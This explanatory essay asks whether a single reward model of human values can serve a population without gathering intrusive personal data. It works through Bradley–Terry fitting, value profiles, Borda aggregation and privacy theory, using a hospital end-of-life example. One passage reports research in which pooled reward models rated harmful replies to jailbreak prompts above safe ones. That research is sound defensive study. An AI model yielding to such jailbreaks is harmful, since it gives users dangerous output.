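# Can one general model capture human values, and what would it cost in privacy?

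## What would a single model of human values be, and why does it raise a privacy question?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want or care about. Some proposals rely on value learning, in which the system infers what people value from evidence, such as their answers to questions or their past choices, instead of having engineers write the values in by hand. The most ambitious version would build one model of human values and use it to pick whatever is best for a whole population. A common objection is that people differ. If they differ enough, the system needs information about particular people, including some they would rather keep private.

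Suppose a hospital region has 10,000 adults. Its doctors sometimes treat patients who are dying, cannot speak and have left no instructions, and the region wants a default for them. Under one default, comfort first, doctors relieve pain and distress and stop treatments that only delay death. Under the other, they prolong life as far as medicine allows. A person's choice between them depends on their religion, their health, what they watched a parent go through and who they expect at the bedside, which people do discuss, but rarely with hospital administrators.

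### Values, preferences and reward models

A value is a lasting priority that guides a person's choices across many situations. A preference is a person's ranking of particular options. Suppose a woman believes that only God may end a life. That belief is a value, and it guides her view of capital punishment as well as decisions about her own death. Her ranking of prolonged treatment above comfort care after a severe stroke is a preference. Her neighbour may have the same preference because he wants to live to see his daughter's wedding in June. Their rankings are identical, but his may change after the wedding, while hers will stay the same.

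Researchers get at preferences in two ways. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, in a survey, a comparison or a conversation. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as turning down a third round of chemotherapy. (Behaviour is the main source of evidence in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines.)

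The usual tool for learning from such evidence is a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or answers by how much it predicts people will favour them. In the training of chatbots, raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The training procedure then adjusts the scores until they fit the picks, normally through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

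P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

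The score does not record why anyone picked A. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach partly for this reason in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the rankings misses those reasons and values. They add that giving each outcome a single number assumes a person can always trade one value off against another, which some people cannot or will not do on some matters.

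Much of the research literature ignores the distinction. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% do not specify whose values they refer to.

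The first of those figures is less reliable than it looks. The annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is weak agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper works with preferences or principles, but the search began from four landmark papers on training with human feedback, so it would naturally find many papers that work with preferences. The sample also stops in 2024. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also notes that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" without precision, so the problem is probably real, though its exact extent is unknown.

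Preferences are also only one possible aim for a system. A system acting for a dying patient could follow her instructions, such as a signed form refusing a ventilator, or her intentions, which matter when the form fails to foresee her case. It could follow her revealed preferences, meaning those her choices suggest, or her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she had the facts and reasoned well. It could serve her interests, regardless of what she thinks they are. Or it could act on moral values, doing what she or her society believes ought to be done. These aims can easily conflict. For example, a man who has avoided doctors all his life out of fear may reveal a preference for no treatment but, if properly informed, want a good deal of it.

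They also require very different amounts of information. A signed form is one document, but to work out an informed preference, a system needs the patient's beliefs, her mistakes, and some idea of what she would conclude without them. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, a system would have to work this out for everyone.

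### Three designs that pass under one name

"A single model of human values" can mean at least two different machines, and people often confuse both with a third.

A general model is one reward model applied to everyone, with no input about the person concerned. According to Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developers who use such a model are in effect assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper, doubts that any such user exists. The design is attractive for privacy because the model needs no information about a patient before it acts for her. People still have to supply the training answers, but those can be anonymous, with no names and nothing to show which answers came from the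 same person.

A shared-structure model has a part common to everyone, plus a few numbers or sentences describing each person. *LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025) builds one by learning a small set of basic scores from many users and giving each user their own weights for combining them. In the hospital region, the basic scores might be comfort and length of life. Suppose comfort-first care rates 0.9 on comfort and 0.2 on length, and prolonging life rates 0.3 and 0.8. A patient who puts a weight of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on length gets 0.76 for comfort-first care and 0.40 for prolonging life. For a patient with the opposite weights, the totals are 0.34 and 0.70. If the two patients' weights are averaged, both options score 0.55, so a general model built on the average could not recommend one option over the other for either patient.

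Those two weights form a value profile, a short description of one person's values. In this case, anyone who reads the profile can learn how that person would like to die, even though the weights look harmless.

To learn the weights, the system needs linked data, meaning answers known to come from the same person, even if nobody knows that person's name. Barreto and colleagues call this a small extra requirement, since their method needs only a non-identifying label on each rater. A newcomer then must supply a few example choices, which the system uses to work out her weights while the common part stays fixed. For learning what holds across the population, the error bound that Barreto and colleagues derive is tightest when each answer in a fixed budget comes from a different person, whereas a personal profile needs several answers from one person.

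A model can allow for individual differences without detecting any. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, so that setting the deviations to zero leaves a general model. The researchers fitted this model to two datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. On one, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing every personal deviation changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On the other, the personal terms gave no reliable gain either. The method did recover personal differences that the researchers had planted in synthetic data, though they caution that it could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. Choosing between two chatbot answers is also very different from choosing how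 to die. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that personal data always improves a model enough to justify the loss of privacy.

An individual model is a separate reward model for each person. This design needs the most data about each person, because it can't fill gaps with what was learned from other people. Researchers in medical ethics have long discussed a "patient preference predictor", which would use facts such as age, race and income to guess what an incapacitated patient would want. This is population inference, which means concluding something about a person from what is true of people like them. Critics objected that a decision about someone's treatment ought to rest on that person's own values. In response, a newer proposal, the personalised predictor, comes close to an individual model. It would further train a large language model on the patient's emails, blog posts,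 social media, purchases and browsing history.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the newer proposal fails too. If the patient's records clearly state what she wanted, her family and doctors should read that statement, with its date and context, and don't need a model to imitate her. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on correlations from its general training and presents them in her voice. Marchegiani would replace the model with a search tool that retrieves the patient's actual words. Marchegiani's examples of relevant evidence are discussions of religious or cultural values, conversations with family about what one would want, and reflections on risk. Retrieving the patient's words is more honest than imitating her, but someone still has to give the tool access to these personal records.

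### What counts as a loss of privacy

Whether any of this is intrusive depends on what privacy is. One long-standing view is that privacy is a form of control. Austin (2019), in *Re-Reading Westin*, traces the most cited version to Alan Westin's book *Privacy and Freedom*, which defines privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. Westin was still using essentially the same definition 36 years later, in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003).

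The other answer concerns where information travels. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, holds that each setting has norms about what information people may gather there and where it may go next, and that a loss of privacy is a breach of those norms. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit* gives the example that most people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would mind a great deal if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Nissenbaum's later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes any flow of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes.

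Suppose the woman with the religious conviction mentions it to her nurse. She is both sender and subject, the nurse is the recipient, the information is a belief that bears on treatment, and the terms are that she shares it in confidence, for the sake of her care. If the nurse tells the night doctor without asking her, the patient has no control over the disclosure, but few people would think the nurse did wrong. If the hospital passes the remark to a company building a model of the region's values, the recipient and the terms both change. If she ticked a consent box at admission, this might be acceptable on the control account, but it could still be a breach on Nissenbaum's.

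Inference poses a different problem for each account. A system that works out the woman's faith from her shopping has learned something she never told anyone, without giving her a chance to refuse. This is hard to fit into a theory about controlling what one communicates. Nissenbaum's theory fits the case better, since someone has moved facts from a shop into a decision about medical treatment. But critics point out that the norms it relies on are often contested, especially where practice changes fast, and no hospital has settled customs about value models.

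### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the objection to a single model of human values runs as follows:

1. To choose well for a population, a system must know how outcomes rank for its members.
2. Members rank them differently, in ways that general facts about people do not predict.
3. A system can learn those differences only from information about individuals.
4. Collecting or inferring that information is intrusive.

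If all four premises are true, no system can choose well for a population without intruding on the people in it. This conclusion no longer follows if any premise is false, though a weaker version might still hold. The premises are different kinds of claims, so each needs its own test.

The first depends partly on what "choose well" means. To set one default for 10,000 adults, the hospital region may need to know only how many of them favour comfort first, not who they are. It needs much more information to treat each patient as that patient would wish.

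How far people differ is an empirical question, and some evidence favours the objection. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* used the World Values Survey, a large international poll, to test whether language models could predict a respondent's judgements from a sample of that person's other statements. The leading models of the day were right 55% to 65% of the time, and demographic facts were no substitute for a precise description of the individual. The models did poorly even with information about the individual, so personal data, even if necessary for serving people as they are, may be far from sufficient.

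The third premise depends on whether a system could get its information by watching what people do or by asking them, and on how much each method reveals about them. Technical remedies are relevant to the fourth. One of them, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

This matters only if people's values differ. If the 10,000 people want much the same thing at the end of life, a general model would serve them, and nobody would need to keep records on individuals.

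## How much do people's values have in common?

Psychologists have asked people in dozens of countries what matters to them, and the answers have more in common than the second premise suggests. That premise is that people rank outcomes differently, and that general facts about them, such as nationality, age or income, do not predict how they will rank them.

### The same values in a different order

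The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known theory of the values people share. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) sorts values into ten types by the goal behind each one: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). His evidence came from 97 samples in 44 countries. A later version divides the list more finely, into 19 values.

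The types form a circle. Neighbouring types are compatible because one course of action can serve both, so a person who seeks power often seeks achievement too. Types on opposite sides conflict. For example, people who rank stimulation high tend to rank tradition low, because it is hard to seek novelty while keeping to inherited customs.

On this theory, people everywhere recognise all ten values but rank them differently. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement, because ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, even if the circle makes many of those rankings unlikely. In the hospital region, two patients could understand each other's values and still need different care. One who puts tradition first may want to follow her church's teaching about dying, while one who puts self-direction first may want to decide for himself when treatment stops.

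In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries in how people rank values. They compared three sets of surveys that measure values in different ways. The surveys covered students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries, for a total of about 169,000 people. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity values varied in the way one would expect if each culture had its own shared outlook.

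Researchers often quantify such comparisons by splitting the variance in people's answers into variance between countries and variance within them. Suppose people in two countries of equal size rate the importance of comfort at the end of life from 0 to 1. The national averages are 0.5 and 0.6, and the individual ratings in each country have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance between the countries is 0.0025 and the variance within them is 0.04, so nationality accounts for about 6% of the total. A doctor who knew a patient's nationality would learn very little about how much that patient values comfort. The other 94% of the variance is between people in the same country, so a small national share is not evidence that neighbours agree. It supports the second half of the premise, because it makes nationality one more general fact that predicts little.

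The split may also be recent. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, formal education and the internet have made countries more alike while making the people within each country more different from one another. She thinks Fischer and Schwartz would probably not have got their result a few decades earlier. If she is right, the balance between national and individual differences changes over time, and a model fitted to one generation's answers could go out of date.

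### Are values simple enough to learn?

People's values might differ a great deal, but in only a few respects. Some alignment writers think human values must have low dimensionality, meaning that a small number of separate quantities is enough to describe a person's values. The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. It claims that without such a bottleneck, any system would need far too many examples to learn human values from behaviour.

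The essay's arithmetic uses a formula from the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. It applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers the rewards behind the actions:

m ≥ [2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2k / δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of dimensions, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ sets the time horizon. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), a thousand dimensions require roughly 20 billion demonstrations. Ten dimensions require about 120 million, which is nearly 200 times fewer but still an enormous number.

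However, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for learning. It doesn't show that learning fails with fewer, so the calculation can't establish that thousand-dimensional values are unlearnable. It therefore doesn't prove the essay's claim that human values are learnable only because of a bottleneck.

The essay proposes a test in which researchers ask people to make many pairwise comparisons on questions of value and track how well a model predicts the next answer. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should stop improving much after around 150 comparisons. The test is useful, but predictions could also level off because people don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how well any model can predict them. The chatbot comparisons that Eldagla and colleagues studied can't settle the question, because personal terms barely improved prediction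 there and so there was no substantial improvement that could level off.

The essay also draws evidence from language models, where a few directions in the model's internal activity seem to account for much of the effect of preference training. A commenter objects that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant". Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it those numbers, because they mean something only to a system that already knows what an elephant is. Another objection is that simple drives can produce complicated values, since a brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience.

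A separate essay, *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, very roughly estimates the length of the shortest program that would produce human values at 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. The low end is a small shelf of books on looking after people, and the high end is a library with a hundred textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. This is compatible with low dimensionality, because a few numbers may be enough to record how much pain, dignity and family each matter to a particular patient, even if explaining what they are takes a library. The size of the library hardly matters for privacy, since most of it concerns people in general and the few numbers are what a patient might want to keep to herself.

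Other critics doubt that there is one well-defined thing to learn. They think people's values contradict each other and shift with mood, company and age. They also think "values" is an observer's summary of behaviour, and that several different summaries might fit the same behaviour equally well. They can draw on good evidence from psychology. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. Presumably nearly all of the students valued kindness, yet only 10% of those in a hurry offered help, compared with about 63% of those with time to spare.

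*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* replies that we would expect inconsistency if a crude, compressed set of drives has to handle every situation. That explains how a simple source could produce messy behaviour, but it gives no reason to think the source is simple. The critics' point also weakens the premise in one respect, because if some of the variation between people comes from who was in a hurry that day, no file on their lasting values would predict it, however intrusive.

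### How much does knowing a person help?

One can also set the theory aside and measure how much better a model predicts people when it is given information about them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this with six datasets in which each rater gave several ratings. The ratings cover American and British opinions, hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations, moral judgements, and choices between chatbot answers.

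For each rater, a language model read some of the ratings and wrote a value profile in plain English. A profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model then used the profile to predict the rater's other ratings. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, for each of five random splits. For comparison, they trained versions that received the rater's demographic details, the past ratings themselves, or nothing about the rater.

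They measured what each description was worth by how far it reduced the model's prediction error:

usable information = L(nothing) − L(description)

The loss L is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rating the person actually chose. In an invented example, a model that knows nothing about a rater always gives her actual rating a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit. If her past ratings raise the probability to 0.64, the loss falls by 0.356 bits, and if a written profile raises it to 0.60, the loss falls by 0.263 bits. The profile has kept 0.263/0.356, or 74%, of the usable information. In the real data, the best profiles kept over 70% on each of the four large datasets. These percentages are shares of the improvement in loss, which may itself be modest, as it is in the example.

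Demographic details added little, usually too little to distinguish from chance, except in the survey of American opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a great deal. Profiles beat demographics on every other dataset that had both. This supports the second half of the premise fairly well, since general facts about people are a poor guide to how they judge things outside politics.

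Sorensen and colleagues then asked whether every rater needed a profile of their own. They took 100 of the profiles, searched for the two, four or eight that together fitted everyone best, and assigned each rater to the closest one. (The two smallest datasets gave noisy results, so the comparison is worth making only for the other four.)

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | How well a few shared profiles did |
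|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | Two kept 60% of the usable information; eight roughly matched individual profiles |
| OpinionQA | American opinions | About 10,000 | Two kept 51%; eight roughly matched individual profiles |
| Hate speech | Whether a comment is hateful | 864 | Kept 20% or more, but well short of individual profiles |
| ValuePrism | Whether an act is moral | About 4,500 | Kept 20% or more, but well short of individual profiles |

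On some questions, people fall into a few groups. For toxicity, the main division is between people who tolerate offensive language and people who react strongly to it, and every demographic group includes both. For American opinions, the two groups are largely liberals and conservatives. On hate speech and moral judgements, a few groups capture much less of the variation between people. Sorensen and colleagues say they can't fully tell whether people vary in more ways on these topics or their method missed the right groups.

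The ValuePrism result is weak evidence about how much one person's moral judgements differ from another's, because the researchers treated each value, right or duty in the dataset, rather than each person, as a rater. The result shows that thousands of moral considerations don't reduce to eight, which is unsurprising.

Grouping people could help protect their privacy, which is partly why Sorensen and colleagues propose it. Recording which of eight groups a person belongs to takes only three bits. But the method still needs some of a person's ratings to assign them to a group, and even a single bit can be revealing if it separates liberals from conservatives.

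### Describing people with a few numbers

Groups force everyone into a box. Low-dimensional reward models, such as LoRe from the previous section, let people fall anywhere between the boxes. With three shared components, person i's score for an option x is:

rᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁c₁(x) + wᵢ₂c₂(x) + wᵢ₃c₃(x)

The c's are the shared components and the w's are the person's own weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) groups LoRe with methods such as PAL and variational preference learning, which differ in how they determine each person's numbers.

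Suppose the hospital region's model adds a third component, time with family, to comfort and length of life. Comfort-first care, which a patient can often have at home, now gets 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and prolonging life in intensive care gets 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. Three patients might then come out as follows:

| Patient | Weight on comfort | Weight on length | Weight on family | Comfort first | Prolong life |
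|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes only God may end a life | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | **0.64** |
| Fears pain above all | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.74** | 0.38 |
| Wants her grandchildren near | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.58** | 0.46 |

The grandmother cares twice as much about length of life as about comfort, but she still does better with comfort-first care because it lets her have her family around her. A model with only the comfort and length components would score comfort-first care at 0.26 and intensive care at 0.38, so it would select intensive care.

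The system has to infer these components from people's choices. According to Kang's paper, whether it can depends on how diverse the users are. If everyone who supplied training answers cared exactly half as much about family as about comfort, their choices would reveal only a combined score, comfort plus half of family, and not the two parts separately. Adding a thousand more people who weigh the two the same way wouldn't help, but adding one person who cares about family and little about comfort would help a lot.

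Kang's condition requires users' weights together to cover every direction in which a mistake about the components could change someone's best option. They don't need to cover differences that would never change a recommendation. He measures success by regret, the total loss from recommending something other than each person's best option. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best guess keeps its expected regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class.

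So a system may need data from unusual people more than it needs data from many people. This makes privacy harder to protect, because unusual people are often the easiest to recognise.

The theorem assumes that people's scores really are weighted sums of shared components and that each person's best option beats the rest by a clear margin. The woman in the first row of the table may think no amount of comfort could outweigh her belief. If so, 0.7 misrepresents her, even though it yields the right choice here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to single scores also applies to weighted sums. Kang himself calls the practical evidence for personalised models mixed. Some studies report that they beat a general model, while others find that a general model often does as well or better.

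### Agreement on a word

All of these methods start from ratings or choices among options researchers have already picked. When people describe what they want in their own words, some of the apparent agreement disappears. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open answers from people in 75 countries to PRISM, a survey that asked them to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave. The researchers sorted the answers using a list of values based partly on Schwartz's theory.

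Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by helpfulness and friendliness at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from harm at 21%.

Most people who asked for truth just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who went further meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. Others wanted every side of a question so that they could make up their own minds, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular and saw political correctness or censorship as the main obstacle. If a patient asks whether a herbal supplement shrinks tumours and an AI system replies that oncologists agree it does not, people who want expert consensus get what they asked for, but someone who distrusts official opinion might call the answer evasive. A reward model trained on the general preference for truthful answers therefore still needs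 a way to determine which answers count as truthful.

People asked for opposite things on some matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. These conflicts are better evidence of disagreement than the low percentages who mentioned most values. The answers averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness probably still wants it.

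The survey has other limits. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the sample is less representative than its 75 countries suggest. Sorting the answers also took a lot of judgement, and two people who independently sorted the same 10% sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

### Where one model is enough

A general model suits questions where nearly everyone would rank the options the same way. For example, hardly anyone wants the wrong dose of a drug or pain that serves no purpose. Schwartz's shared values probably account for a fair amount of this agreement, though more by ruling out terrible options than by helping people choose between reasonable ones.

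One general model can also work where people differ, as long as they can tell it what they want when they use it. Many PRISM respondents wrote instructions that included an exception, for example that AI should never sound human unless a user asks it to. A default that changes on request can serve people on both sides, and the developer doesn't need to keep a record of each person's preference.

A general model would wrongly predict what many people find toxic and what political opinions they hold, but a rough label for each person would correct much of that error. Whether the label is intrusive depends on what it reveals. Most people would mind less if a company knew they tolerated swearing than if it knew how they voted.

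The choice between comfort and longer life is a harder case. None of these studies asked people how they want to die, so they don't show whether the region's 10,000 adults fall into two groups or two hundred. But the choice depends on faith, family and fear, which age and income are unlikely to predict well, and a patient who can no longer speak can't ask for an exception to the default. The second premise is therefore probably true for such a patient.

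## What goes wrong when one model is fitted to everyone's answers?

The third premise is that a system can learn how people differ only from information about individuals. The hospital region might try to get around this by collecting thousands of anonymous comparisons, fitting one reward model to all of them, and expecting the disagreements to average out. The resulting default wouldn't suit everyone, and often it isn't even the best compromise for the population as a whole. Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't fix this.

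### How the scores are fitted

To fit a Bradley–Terry model, training searches for the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the following sum over all the answers, where r is again the score and σ the logistic function:

L = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The less probable a pick is under the model, the more it adds to L. With only two options, the best-fitting score difference makes the predicted probability equal the observed share of picks. If 517 of 1,000 answers favour comfort first, the fitted difference is ln(517/483), or about 0.07.

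That is a sensible estimate if one person gave all 1,000 answers. She wavers because the options are nearly tied for her, and how often she picks each one measures how strongly she prefers it. But the formula gives the same estimate if 1,000 people gave one answer each, even though the 51.7% could then come from people who hardly waver and simply disagree with each other.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the identity of the person answering, lapses of attention, and differences in how raters understand their instructions.

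### Two populations with the same answers

Suppose the region has one of two populations. In population A, everyone leans slightly towards comfort. In population B, most people lean moderately towards comfort, but a large minority strongly favours prolonging life.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for comfort minus score for prolonging life | +0.07 for everyone | +1 for 70% of people, −4 for 30% |
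| Average difference | +0.07 | −0.5 |
| Anonymous answers favouring comfort | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| People who favour comfort both times, if asked twice | 26.7% | 37.4% |

The difference in A is 0.0686 before rounding. In B, the majority picks comfort 73.1% of the time and the minority 1.8% of the time, so the population as a whole picks it 51.7% of the time (0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517). The average score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, which favours prolonging life. A model fitted to anonymous answers gives +0.07 for both populations, so it recommends comfort for both. Judged by the average score, that is right for A and wrong for B.

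A million more anonymous answers would still split 51.7% to 48.3%. The region couldn't even use them to count how many people lean towards comfort, since everyone in A does but only 70% of people in B do.

Now suppose each person answers twice, and the two answers are independent given that person's scores. In A, the chance that someone chooses comfort both times is 0.517², or 26.7%. In B it is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.018², or 37.4%, because people with firmer views repeat their answers more often. The region can now tell the two populations apart, but it needs data that links each person's two answers, though not their names.

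The example assumes that scores are comparable between people, so that a difference of 4 for one person is four times as large as a difference of 1 for another. The answers don't guarantee this. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a difference comes from how consistently a person chooses, and a consistent person doesn't necessarily care more than a hesitant one. If scores aren't comparable, −0.5 isn't a meaningful measure of what is best for B, though the two populations still differ and anonymous answers still hide this.

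### The voting rule inside the model

With two options, the pooled model just follows the majority of answers. With more than two, it follows a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative:

B(x) = average over alternatives y of P(a random person picks x over y)

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores always rank options in order of their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to any single score can reduce L, so each option's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, B(x). An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the option with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. The equality between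 predicted and observed win rates goes back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank x below y even when every rater prefers x.

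Borda's rule tends to favour the middle option. An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, has three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
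| **Average score** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with the other two, and each of the others wins 49.8%. The pooled model therefore ranks it first, although no type strongly favours it. The margin is tiny, but training the chatbot hard on the scores can turn it into a large difference in behaviour.

Borda rewards broad acceptability and penalises divisive options, as Halpern and colleagues note, and some people would count this in its favour. A medium-length summary is a reasonable compromise, but a half-measure between comfort care and intensive care might be the treatment that both groups of patients least want.

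The rule can also pick a different winner when an option that is nobody's first choice is added. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, adapted here to a hospital, half the patients score comfort at 6 and prolonging life at 1, and the other half score them at 3 and 9. Prolonging life has the higher average, 5 to 4.5, and also the higher Borda count. If a third treatment that everyone scores at 2 is added, the Borda count becomes about 0.62 for comfort and 0.55 for prolonging life, so comfort wins. Everyone prefers comfort to the third treatment, but the first group prefers the third treatment to prolonging life, and those losses are enough to reverse the result.

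In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that rules based only on rankings can't avoid every defect of this sort. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one person a dictator all at once. Borda's rule fails to ignore irrelevant options. Averaging scores gets around Arrow's theorem because scores contain more information than rankings, but a system then needs scores that can be compared between people.

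### Does this happen with real answers?

Shirali and colleagues looked for the problem in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party (7%), and used each group's answers to estimate its score for each option.

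The Borda count put option C first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The average score put option D first, which was the Republicans' first choice and the second choice of those with no party leaning. The Borda winner also depended on how often each option appeared in the simulated comparisons. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others changed the winner.

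The same effect found in the car example also appears in survey data. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing how often options appeared could change the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top choice in 136. In about half of those 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. A developer can therefore influence the result by choosing which answers to show raters, even if nobody changes their mind.

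But the surveys are an imperfect test. Respondents picked one answer about themselves and never compared the options in pairs, so the researchers inferred the scores from a model of choice. A Republican who says she is "not at all likely" to buy an electric car hasn't said that she wants that answer for everyone. The results show that Borda's rule can fail on realistic distributions of opinion, but they don't measure how often deployed chatbots go wrong because of it.

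Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average score if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. Disagreement then acts like random noise, which is plausible when raters differ only because they are tired or careless, but not when one option matters enormously to a minority. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US federal aid for low-income students. Including the information has the higher average score, because it is a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the minority, but the pooled model learns to leave it out.

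Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect such cases without knowing who gave which answer, by training a model to predict a range of scores for each chatbot response instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and hid which was which. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. When they used the low end of the predicted range, the best version reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

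So anonymous data can contain useful signs of disagreement. But the method relies on assumptions about how scores are distributed. Shirali and colleagues proved that no estimator in a class covering most practical methods can reliably recover the amount of disagreement from anonymous comparisons. In the hospital region, A and B would produce identical data, so the method would have to give the same answer for both.

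### What linked answers make possible

Shirali and colleagues first show that the only well-defined target for a single model for everyone is a weighted sum of people's scores. This is because choices depend only on the differences between scores. If a patient scores comfort at 0 and prolonging life at 3, scores of 10 and 13 would produce the same choices. However much data we have on her choices, we can't tell which pair of scores is hers, so a sound rule for combining people's scores has to give the same result for either pair.

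One possible rule selects the option whose lowest score from any patient is highest. Suppose the first patient scores comfort at 0 and prolonging life at 3, while another scores comfort at 3 and prolonging life at 1. The lowest scores are 0 for comfort and 1 for prolonging life, so the rule selects prolonging life. Adding 10 to both of the first patient's scores doesn't change her preferences, but the lowest scores become 3 for comfort and 1 for prolonging life, so the rule selects comfort. A weighted sum selects the same option before and after the change, because adding 10 to both of her scores raises the two options' totals equally.

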